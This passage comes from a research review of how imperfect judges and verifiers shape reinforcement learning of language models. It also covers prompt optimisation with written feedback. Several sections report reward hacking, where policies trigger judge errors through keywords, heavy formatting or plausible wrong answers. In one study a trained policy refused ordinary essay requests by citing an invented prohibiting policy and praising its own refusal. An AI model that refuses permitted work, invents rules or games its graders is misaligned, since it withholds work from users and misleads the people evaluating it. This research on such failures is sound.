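where η is the learning rate. As long as the policy is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers become steadily rarer until they disappear. If J is zero, the policy drifts at random. If J is below zero, wrong answers take over, even if the policy was mostly right to begin with.

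According to this model, a judge with a J of 0.3 should eventually train a policy as accurate as one trained by a perfect judge, but it would take longer. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. No judge can help with a question that the policy never gets right, because there is no right approach to reinforce. Under the model, when a question has several right approaches, the one that is most common at the start also crowds out the others.

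The researchers tested the model by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight programs per problem. They used software tests to determine which programs were right, then flipped some of the results at random, independently for each program. Before training, the policy's accuracy was about 12.8% on 594 other problems. The table shows its accuracy after two passes through the training problems, averaged over five runs.

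| J | FPR | FNR | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% |

The directions of the results match the model. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly severe for a judge only slightly worse than chance. One possible reason is that the training software gave zero reward to any response over the length limit. If the failing policy wrote longer responses, more of its correct answers would have received no reward, which would have lowered J further.

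Every noisy run was still behind clean training when the experiment ended, so the experiment doesn't show that noisy training eventually catches up. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about what would have happened later.

Wrong acceptances do more harm than wrong rejections at the same J of 0.3, which can be explained by GRPO dividing rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose the policy has a 12.8% chance of solving each problem. The strict judge, which never accepts a wrong program, passes only 4% of programs, so its rewards vary little and GRPO amplifies them. The lenient judge passes 74%, so its rewards vary much more and are amplified less. In very large groups, the strict judge's signal would be more than twice as strong as the lenient judge's. In groups of eight, it is only about 25% stronger, because the strict judge fails all eight programs in 73% of groups and the policy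 learns nothing from those groups.

Rad and colleagues connect the difference to their model's result that the last wrong answers disappear faster when the judge never rejects a right answer (an FNR of zero). But that result would favour the lenient judge, and it applies only late in training, when nearly every answer is right. The formula suggests that wrong acceptances do more harm while the policy is mostly wrong, and that wrong rejections become more harmful once it is mostly right.

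### Why the same error rate can cost little or a lot

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) found that a policy could tolerate a lot of noise. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, and measured roughly what share of the tests it passed on 90 other problems. For each training problem, the policy wrote a group of 16 programs, and with a set probability the researchers inverted every test result in the group. At each rate up to 20%, the policy's score late in training was within one percentage point of the 89.0% it reached without noise. At 30%, the score was about two points lower. The policy's best score fell by 8 points when they inverted 40% of groups and by 30 points at 50%. These estimates are rough, and the true effect at 20% could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

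Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) found similar tolerance of noise in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit*, using an older training method, PPO. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark even when the team flipped the rewards for 40% of maths questions, compared with 75.9% without noise.

El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses, mostly with Dr. GRPO. On the MATH benchmark, an FPR of 0.30 and an FNR of 0.40 cut Qwen3-4B's final accuracy from 52.2% to 24.9%. Their largest loss was 31 points, for Llama-3.2-1B on school maths problems when J was only 0.1.

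Part of the disagreement comes from whether the errors affect whole questions or single answers. Inverting every reward in a question's group of answers reverses each advantage without changing its size. If this happens to 20% of groups, 80% of the updates are right and 20% are backwards, which leaves 60% of the clean signal on average. A group of 16 wrong answers still does no harm, because all 16 get the same reward, inverted or not. But if the judge errs independently on 10% of answers, there is an 81% chance that at least one of those 16 will pass, and the policy will learn from the error. These errors cancel out over many groups but make training more erratic.

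Plesner and colleagues compared the two kinds of error directly and found that flipping 10% of single programs or single tests lowered the best score by 3 to 5 points, while inverting 10% of whole groups lowered it by less than one. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs. Real errors probably fall between the two kinds. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.53 between errors on answers to the same question, although Gupta and Joshi note that some of this may only reflect how hard the question was.

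The amount of training also matters. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, and the policy saw each problem about 33 times (260 steps of 48 problems, drawn from a set of 374). Over that many passes, fresh errors largely cancel out, but the errors of a judge that misreads the same problem every time would not. Rad and colleagues stopped after two passes, so their noisy runs had much less time to catch up.

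Developers often add a penalty, known as a KL penalty, for moving the policy away from the starting model. Training settles where the judge's reward balances this penalty, so when random errors weaken the reward signal, the policy stays closer to the starting model. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that random errors then lower the final accuracy however long training lasts. In their formula, with a strong penalty of 1 and a starting accuracy of 20%, the policy reaches 68% with a perfect judge but only 46% with a judge that has a false positive rate of 0.10 and a false negative rate of 0.30. With a penalty a tenth as strong, both policies end above 99%, so a weak penalty can't explain large losses by itself.

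Neither Plesner and colleagues nor Rad and colleagues used such a penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues did, according to Gupta and Joshi, and also trained for a fixed number of passes without clipping, which limits how far one update can change an answer's probability. Restoring clipping in a short test raised the noisy result by about 6 points. The studies differ in too many ways to tell how much of the loss each choice caused.

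The effect of judging errors also depends on the model being trained, but a developer can't assume that one model family is robust and another fragile. In the experiments by Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30% of questions, although the resulting J of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. Yet in El Mansouri and colleagues' test, errors that lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 27 points lowered Llama-3.2-3B's by only 0.2.

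Even the results showing that training tolerates random errors may not carry over to a model judge. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 70.4%, compared with 81.7% when 40% of groups were inverted. The judge result comes from a single run, but the judge's errors were probably not random.

### Inconsistent scores

When a judge gives graded scores, an error can make a good answer look worse than average. Suppose eight answers deserve an average of 7 out of 10, and one of them deserves 7.5. Its advantage before scaling should be +0.5. If the judge gives it 6.5 and scores the others correctly, the group's average falls to 6.875 and the advantage becomes −0.375. Training then makes this answer less likely, even though it is better than average.

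Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, calculate how often the sign comes out right. For an answer whose true quality is one standard deviation from the group's average, and judging errors that are independent and follow a bell curve, the probability is

Φ(√SNR ÷ √(1 − 1/G))

where G is the group size, SNR is the variance of the answers' true quality divided by the variance of the judge's errors, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. In a group of eight, the sign is right 86% of the time if the errors vary as much as the answers do, and 70% of the time if their standard deviation is twice as large. Answers closer to the average fare worse.

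To measure how inconsistent judges are, one experiment used 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people, with 55 versions of each that changed the order or wording but not the plan. For medium and good plans for eight people, Gemini 3 Flash's scores for different versions of the same plan had a standard deviation of about 1.25 points. Rerunning this judge on the same text would not have revealed that variation, because it gave identical text the same score every time. Scoring with a fixed rubric roughly halved the variance for groups of eight but increased it for groups of two.

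Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small inconsistencies in a judge's scores. If a judge gives seven equally good answers 7.0 and an eighth 7.1, the eighth gets an advantage of about 2.6, the same as if it had scored 9. Graded scores produce fewer ties than pass-or-fail marks, which often helps training, but they also separate some answers that are equally good.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves in a simplified setting that a wrong reward for an answer has almost no effect if the policy hardly ever writes that answer. It also shows that a policy can get stuck on a mediocre answer that it writes often, so a judge that wrongly gives that answer a low score can speed up learning. The same error can therefore help one starting model and hurt another.

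### Why random rewards improved some Qwen models

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) reported that Qwen2.5-Math models improved on maths benchmarks after training on random rewards. This is unexpected because random rewards have a J of zero, so a policy trained on them should only drift.

Random rewards can improve a model, and this may be because clipping favours whatever the model already tends to write. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping explanation and argues that a stronger model writes fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes.

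Another explanation is that the models had already seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards clearly raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 but did little for Llama-3.1-8B, or harmed it. It attributes the gains to benchmark questions in Qwen's training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that this kind of training switches the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* adds that a mismatch in prompt format probably made the starting model look weaker than it was, so some of the measured gain may come from learning the format.

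Mao, Yu and colleagues tested these explanations in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (September 2026), using OLMo-2, an open model whose developers published copies from many points in its training. The test problems were newly generated arithmetic, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. They took one copy from the end of general pre-training and another from slightly later, after the developers had begun adding more task-focused data. Each copy wrote a set of answers, and the researchers trained both copies on both sets, giving the two copies the same random rewards for a given set. They ran each combination of copy and answer set 16 times.

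| Copy that wrote the answers | Copy trained | Accuracy before | Average gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later copy gained more from the same answers and the same rewards, so the number of mistakes that happened to earn a reward can't be the whole explanation. Memorised answers can't be either, although they may still explain much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500. The best results are not typical. The other 15 runs in the row with the 80% run gained less than half a point on average.

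Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a maths problem, one run's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. They conclude that random-reward training can bring out an ability the model already has but doesn't reliably use. This fits their results, but it explains less about what changes inside models than about which models improve.

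Random rewards also differ from consistently wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhu and Kang (2026) that replaced every reference answer with one of the model's own supposedly wrong answers. MATH-500 accuracy ended 9 points lower than with clean labels, although 16.4% of the replacement answers turned out to be right.

### Checking whether the judge deserves the credit

A policy trained with a judge may improve for reasons other than the judge's verdicts. It may have learned the answer format, recalled benchmark answers or begun to use an ability that almost any training would have brought out.

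A useful control repeats the training from the same starting model but shuffles the verdicts among the answers to each question. Each question keeps the same number of passes, so the advantages stay the same size but no longer depend on which answers the judge preferred. If the policy gains 12 points with the real verdicts and 8 with the shuffled ones, the real verdicts account for about 4 of those 12 points. Both versions need several runs because one lucky run can produce most of an average gain, as it did with OLMo-2.

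The team should measure accuracy with an anchor check on new problems, and test the starting model in the prompt format that works best for it. Repeating the comparison on a model from another family would show whether the gain depends on something specific to the first model.

If a policy beats the shuffled control, the verdicts carried useful information, but the judge may still be inaccurate. Rad and colleagues' policy improved even with a J of 0.3. A small gain doesn't prove that the judge is bad either. Two copies of OLMo-2 both started at 3.5% and were trained with entirely correct rewards, but the best run reached 8.5% for one copy and 55% for the other.

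## What happens when a model can learn to trigger the judge's errors

Any judge whose J is above zero pushes the policy towards right answers, if slowly, when its errors are random, but not necessarily when they depend on how an answer is written. Suppose half of a policy's answers to the antibiotics question are right. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers that use the review's own vocabulary, which are a fifth of them, and 40% of the rest, which use plain words. Half of the wrong answers sound like sensible medical advice, and the judge accepts 80% of those. The other half are obviously wrong, and it rejects them all.

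| Kind of answer | Share of all answers | Chance of passing | Distance from the average of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, in the review's vocabulary | 10% | 0.90 | +0.45 |
| Right, in plain words | 40% | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Wrong but plausible | 25% | 0.80 | +0.35 |
| Obviously wrong | 25% | 0 | −0.45 |

Right answers pass 50% of the time overall and wrong ones 40%, so J, the difference between the two rates, is +0.10. GRPO compares each answer's score with the group's average, which is 0.45. The policy's usual right answer scores just below that average, so training makes it less likely and makes the plausible wrong answer more likely.

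J correctly predicts the first step, in which accuracy rises a little because the obviously wrong answers disappear fastest. But J was positive only because the judge rejected those answers, and it turns negative once their share has fallen from 25% to about 16%. If each kind of answer grows or shrinks in proportion to how far its pass rate is from the current average, accuracy rises from 50% to 51% and then falls to about 46%, when the judge is passing nearly 80% of answers. Accuracy recovers only much later, when answers in the review's vocabulary overtake the plausible wrong ones because they pass slightly more often. If the policy never used that vocabulary, the plausible wrong answers would eventually replace all the others.

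### Errors planted in a perfect checker

Egashira and colleagues added systematic errors to an otherwise perfect checker to find out which do the most damage. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Before training, the models got 21% and 16% of these right. The table shows their accuracy on 500 new sums after training.

| What the checker did wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
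|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepted wrong answers at random, half the time | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejected right answers at random, half the time | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejected right answers that used a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepted wrong answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepted any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

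Systematic wrong rejections did little to stop the policies from learning, because they could learn to avoid whatever caused the rejections. Even a checker that rejected every right answer in English only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo fooled the language detector by adding repetitive English words. Either habit would annoy an English-speaking user, but both models still learned to add. A policy can't work around a checker that rejects everything on a topic, because it gets no useful signal about that topic.

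When the judge accepted near misses, the policies stopped improving. By about step 50, nearly every answer passed, which left GRPO little to learn from. The judge errors triggered by the words "Certainly" and "python" look almost identical, but the first also led to a plateau, while the second destroyed the models' ability to do the task.

The difference lay in what came with the word. A policy rewarded for "Certainly" opened with it and then worked through the sum, usually correctly. A policy rewarded for "python" wrote some code, followed by an output that it had made up. Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call the conditional advantage of a trigger, *t*:

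C(*t*) = the average advantage, under a perfect checker, of the answers that contain *t*

A trigger's conditional advantage is positive if answers containing it tend to be better than the others in their group. The researchers trained OLMo once for each of 51 three-word phrases, making the checker accept any answer that contained the phrase. "To the result" appeared in 12% of the untrained model's answers and had a conditional advantage of +0.27, and accuracy levelled off at 68% during training. "Reason step by" was about as common but had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The model trained with that phrase ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering, and its accuracy fell to 2%. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage (−0.14) but appeared in only 6% of answers, and the model trained with it stopped using the phrase and reached 89% accuracy.

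A checker with fewer errors can also do more harm. When the researchers halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, so that it allowed only those that were too high or only those that were too low, both models did worse than with the full range. The one-sided reward probably taught them to overestimate or underestimate.

Whether a flaw matters also depends on the policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the checker were perfect. The flaw also did little harm when the checker accepted the word only half the time. A likely reason is that the policy's ordinary answers soon passed more than half the time, which made "python" a below-average choice.

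### Which flaw a policy finds first

Judges sometimes accept answers that contain no solution at all. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of 14 such patterns a policy would exploit first. For each pattern they calculated

exposure = how often the policy writes it × how often the judge accepts it

A pattern's exposure is the rate at which the policy writes it multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it. A pattern written 3% of the time and accepted 60% of the time has an exposure of 1.8%, while one written 1% of the time and accepted 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.9%, even though the judge is worse at catching it. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main training runs. The first pattern to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six.

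A judge's accuracy on a standard test set was a poor guide to whether it would be exploited. One judge was 97.9% accurate but was exploited in all three of its runs on hard questions. The model it was built from was less accurate (93.3%) but was exploited in only one run, because it accepted the empty patterns less often.

Exposure predicts only which pattern spreads first. In several runs, that pattern was later overtaken by one the judge accepted more often, as the plausible wrong answers are by the review's vocabulary in the example above. A pattern can grow only while it passes more often than the group's average. This may also be why exploitation occurred only on hard questions. The vulnerable judges initially passed about a fifth of answers to hard questions and nearly two-thirds of answers to easy ones, so an empty answer that passed was much further above the average on a hard question.

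Lyu and colleagues had to help the policy find the flaws, though, by adding the patterns to its fine-tuning data, because the original policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, had written any of them in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Without that help, it exploited none of the flaws in 300 steps. Gupta and Joshi describe a related experiment in which policies never found two of the eight biases planted in rubric judges.

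### Wrong acceptances that didn't grow

Some flaws give the policy undeserved reward throughout training without the policy getting any better at exploiting them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. Some wrong programs pass those tests, and they do so every time. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 tasks for 400 steps, using the original tests as the reward in some runs and a separate set of about 100 tests per task in others.

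The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the larger set did. But on new tasks, the policies trained on the two sets differed by only 0.20 points, and the data make a gap of more than 0.75 points unlikely. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. This share didn't grow in two other small models trained for twice as long either, although for one of them the experiment could easily have missed a rise of about four points.

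Zhang checked all 2,821 of those programs and confirmed that 48% were wrong, which means over 1,300 rewards went to broken code. Many of the others failed for reasons such as a faulty extra test or a time limit.

Zhang argues that training selected for mistakes the model was already making instead of teaching it new ones. On most of the tasks where wrong programs kept passing, the untrained models had already produced the same wrong outputs. The wrong programs also didn't converge on a single trick. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different.

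This result may differ from the collapse with "python" because of how widely the policy could exploit each flaw. The word earned a reward on every sum, so the policy had to learn only one habit. A missing test rewards a particular bug in a particular task, and learning that bug doesn't help with the next task. This explanation is tentative, because nobody has compared the two flaws directly and Zhang's models and tasks were small. If it is right, a judge that accepts plausible answers is closer to the checker that accepts "python", because sounding plausible can earn a reward on any question.

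### Better judges, and policies that fool them too

In the earlier self-training experiment, a policy could satisfy a judge that had no reference answer while its accuracy stayed flat. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked how much a better judge helps. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on school maths problems, using a range of judges that saw no reference answers. The wrong answers that passed were usually fluent. For example, Qwen2.5-7B, the best judge in the main experiment, accepted a solution that correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

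That judge still performed better than the others. With its threshold set to accept 80% of correct answers at the start, it accepted 16% and 22% of the two policies' wrong answers. Late in training it accepted 47% and 54%, while the other judges accepted between 76% and 99%. The smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% when it was trained with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge. The judge's initial quality therefore matters, but even the best judge led to no clear gain in accuracy. Rewarding the larger policy for correct answers instead improved its accuracy by about five points. The smaller policy made no clear gain even then, so the judge can't be the only reason it failed to improve.

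A judge that reasons before giving its verdict might be harder to fool. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested this on general requests such as writing an essay. They treated OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. They then used each of these judges to train three policies, and scored the results with the gold-standard judge.

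The policies trained by judges that didn't reason soon earned nearly perfect scores from those judges, while their scores from the gold-standard judge fell. Using a larger judge only delayed this. The policies trained by reasoning judges seemed very successful because they scored well with both their own judges and the gold-standard judge. Their gold-standard scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply.

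One of these policies, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, stopped doing what users asked. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, claimed that a policy prohibited writing essays, made up the text of that policy and praised its own refusal. It used this strategy consistently across the 100 examples the researchers inspected. They rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to warn it about the strategy, but the judge still gave the answers high scores.

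The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that wasn't used in the training. On the creative-writing section of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this small policy's answers to those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The two Qwen policies didn't do as well there.

The results for reasoning judges are therefore mixed. If a policy exploited only its own judge's errors, the problem showed up in the gold-standard judge's scores. But some policies exploited both judges, and their scores looked excellent, so the problem could be found only by reading the answers. The smaller reasoning judges had learned from the gold-standard judge's written reasoning and may have picked up its weaknesses, which could partly explain why the same answers fooled both.

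A judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge on a fixed test set would not have predicted how policies trained with it turned out. Liu and colleagues trained two reasoning judges, one with 8 billion parameters that did not learn from the gold-standard judge's reasoning and one with 4 billion that did. Both scored about 86 out of 100 for agreement. Policies trained with the larger judge exploited its errors and scored well only with that judge, while policies trained with the smaller one also scored well with the gold-standard judge. Giving a non-reasoning judge a rubric for each request raised its agreement to nearly 90, but policies trained with it still learned to exploit its errors.

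### A judge that is consistently wrong

In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su (2026) trained four models with four mixtures of rewards and found by accident that one had learned a way to reliably get high scores from its judge. In that run, one of 16, Qwen3-4B trained on questions from HotpotQA, a general-knowledge dataset, and GPT-4o judged its answers against reference answers. After about 400 steps, the model's score on SimpleQA, a separate test with the same judge, jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

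Su checked a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA answers from the end of training. The judge passed 31.3% of them, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer or its main words. The post doesn't explain why 31.3% is so far below the 95% on the training curve. When Su ran the judge on the same answers five times, it passed between 32% and 34% each time, and at least 95% of the answers got the same grade in all five runs. The judge would do very well on the usual test of consistency, even though most of the answers it passed were wrong.

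The policy had learned to write answers with headings, bullet points, bold text and invented sections of "key context". To test whether this style was responsible, Su asked GPT-4o to add similar formatting to the untrained model's answers without changing their content. Their pass rate on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and to 20% when GPT-5 did the reformatting. This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it, because the rewriting models may have corrected some answers, and Su doesn't report how many contained the reference answer afterwards.

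Having a reference answer didn't protect this judge. Su later replaced its long instructions with a five-line prompt and hasn't seen the problem since. But the original prompt caused the problem in only one of 16 runs, so the new one may have a similar weakness that no policy has learned to trigger yet.

### Errors in the judge and errors in the rubric

A rubric adds another way for the reward to be wrong. Suppose the rubric for the antibiotics question requires the answer to state the benefit of the drugs and mention side effects. If the answer leaves out the side effects and the judge marks that criterion as met, the judge has made an error. If the answer covers both points but falsely adds that antibiotics also cure colds, even a perfect judge will give it full marks, because no criterion covers false additions. A better judge can't correct this error because it is in the rubric.

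In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a Scale AI study, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with either GPT-4o mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The pairing with GPT-4o mini is much the same as the one Gunjal and colleagues used in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Three newer models from different companies then checked the judge's verdicts against the same rubrics.

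To measure the judge's errors, the researchers looked at criteria that the policy had only just begun to satisfy, according to the training judge:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three checkers reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

With GPT-4o mini, this rate rose from 39% to 65% during training on medical questions, and from 63% to 75% on science. By the end, most of the policy's apparent new gains were mistakes by the judge. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

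Some of the increase under the weaker judge may have come from the policy running out of real improvements, which would make errors a larger share of the new credits even if their number stayed the same. But the policy trained with GPT-4o mini as the judge also got worse on HealthBench, the separate medical test. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving to the end.

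The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of roughly equal size. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only some parts of a criterion, such as one that gave the benefit but not the side effects. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training.

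To look for errors in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model with the policy trained on medical questions using GPT-OSS-120B. The three checker models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher than the untrained model for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

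The weighting of the rubrics is a plausible reason. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to checking that its claims were true or that it avoided something undesirable. The policy wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Rubric writers can easily list the facts a good answer needs, but they can hardly list every false or irrelevant thing a policy might add.

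This evidence is limited because the preferences without a rubric also came from language models, which may have been wrong about the facts or too strict about length. The researchers also didn't retrain the policy with a better-balanced rubric, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline. But the improvement on HealthBench doesn't refute their explanation, because about three-quarters of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics is also for including things.

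### Why the pattern of errors matters more than their rate

In an October 2026 synthesis of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the outcome of training depends more on the pattern of a judge's errors than on their frequency. Random errors mainly delay learning. If the policy can learn to trigger wrong acceptances, training plateaus or collapses, even if these errors are rare at first. Systematic errors that the policy can't trigger, such as wrong entries in an answer key or the gaps in Zhang's tests, gradually lower accuracy or do limited harm.

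The error rate still matters within each of these groups. Wang's best judge limited the damage, and the stronger judge in the Scale AI study prevented most of it. Gupta and Joshi cite training experiments from *VerifyBench* in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was at the start, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But they found that higher accuracy on a fixed test often brought little benefit in training. One answer checker, xVerify, was far more accurate than the rules it replaced but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

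The conclusion rests on a narrow set of experiments. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and few policies had more than 32 billion parameters. Larger policies may find flaws that these policies did not, or they may solve enough problems correctly that exploiting a flaw no longer earns an above-average reward.

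## Whether written feedback works like a gradient

When a judge's criticism goes to a prompt editor instead of a training algorithm, the judge's FNR, FPR and J no longer predict the effect of its mistakes. In reinforcement learning, random errors partly cancel out because training averages over many answers. Developers of prompt-editing methods often call written feedback a "textual gradient", by analogy with ordinary training. There, a gradient is a list of numbers showing how a small change to each weight would alter the model's error, or loss. If the analogy holds, wrong feedback should reliably make a prompt worse, and occasional mistakes should cancel out. The evidence doesn't support either prediction very well.

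### One step on a medical question

*AutoMedPrompt* (Wu, Koo and colleagues, 2025) prints one complete step. Meta's Llama 3 started with a prompt telling it to be a helpful, creative and smart assistant. Asked whether the anatomy of the aortic arch, the bend in the body's main artery, affects how severe an injury to it is, Llama answered that it does. An OpenAI model acting as the judge called this accurate but asked for a more comprehensive explanation. The next model call turned the criticism into advice on the prompt, such as medical framing, conciseness and attention to statistics. The last call rewrote the prompt to ask for concise, evidence-based answers "without unnecessary details".

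The judge recommended a fuller answer, but two calls later the new prompt called for a shorter one. The method then tests the new prompt on 50 other questions and keeps it only if it beats the best prompt so far. Wu and colleagues added this check because the edits often failed to help or did harm.

Each step has a counterpart in numerical gradient descent:

| Step | Gradient descent | Written feedback |
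|---|---|---|
| Run | The network computes an output from its weights | The model answers using the current prompt |
| Assess | A formula gives the loss, a single number | A judge writes a criticism |
| Trace the cause | The chain rule gives each weight's effect on the loss | A model suggests how the prompt should change |
| Combine examples | Training averages the gradients | The method joins the comments into one text |
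| Update | Each weight takes a small step against its gradient | A model rewrites the prompt |
| Keep or discard | Training normally keeps every step | Many methods keep the new prompt only if it scores better |

The idea goes back to *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023). Its method, ProTeGi, shows a model four of the prompt's errors at a time and asks what is wrong with the prompt. It then edits the prompt accordingly, paraphrases the results and keeps the four most promising candidates for the next round. On four classification tasks, including hate speech detection, this beat the starting prompt by 15.3% on average. Much of the benefit seems to have come from the beam search. In a comparison on three tasks, keeping only one candidate each round scored 0.82, 0.63 and 0.85, about the same as generating candidates without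 iterating (0.80, 0.63 and 0.87). Keeping several candidates each round scored 0.85, 0.67 and 0.88.

In *TextGrad*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to systems in which several models and tools pass text to one another. The feedback travels backwards through the chain, as numerical gradients do in a neural network. They call "gradient" a metaphor, and some of their other borrowed terms are even looser. "Momentum", for example, means showing the editor earlier versions of the prompt. In their prompt experiments, they also kept an edit only if it improved the score on separate questions. With GPT-4o giving feedback on 36 training examples, GPT-3.5's accuracy on school maths problems rose from 72.9% to 81.1%.

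### What the words leave out

Written feedback such as "Mention side effects" lacks the size that a numerical gradient has. If changing one weight would affect the loss three times as much as changing another, its gradient is three times as large, and the developer sets a learning rate that scales every step. With written feedback, the model editing the prompt might add a clause or rewrite the whole prompt, and Pryzant and colleagues let it decide.

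Numerical gradients can also be averaged. If one example gives a weight a gradient of +3 and another gives it −1, the average is +1 and the weight goes down slightly. TextGrad joins the comments end to end, so an editor that receives "be more thorough" and "be more concise" has to reconcile them. The method has no rule that gives nine good comments more weight than one mistaken comment, so the editor may ignore the mistake or add it to the prompt as a tenth instruction.

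Finally, gradient descent offers a limited guarantee. For a smooth loss and a small enough learning rate η,

loss after the step ≈ loss before − η × (length of the gradient)²

so a step against the exact gradient lowers the loss on the examples that produced it. Nothing comparable holds for a rewritten prompt, even if every comment is correct. That's why the check at the end matters so much, and 50 questions is a small check. Wu and colleagues gained 11 points on one medical test but only 2.5 and 2.2 on two others, and a gain of that size amounts to about one question in 50. They acknowledge that their validation sample probably didn't represent the whole dataset.

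### Feedback based on deliberately wrong answers

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested the comparison with gradients by putting wrong answers into the feedback. They used expert-level science questions (GPQA), logic puzzles about who is lying (Web of Lies), and arithmetic with invented operations (Multistep Arithmetic). Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the questions, wrote the feedback and edited the prompts. Each run had ten steps of three questions.

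The researchers created wrong labels by taking the next option in GPQA, making up a random answer in Web of Lies, and adding a random whole number between −10 and 10 in Multistep Arithmetic. The same question always got the same label. They compared the usual chain of feedback calls with a single call that rewrote the prompt directly. In some runs they kept every new prompt, and in others they generated three candidates per step and kept the best one only if it improved on the current prompt. They ran each setting 30 times without this validation and five times with it.

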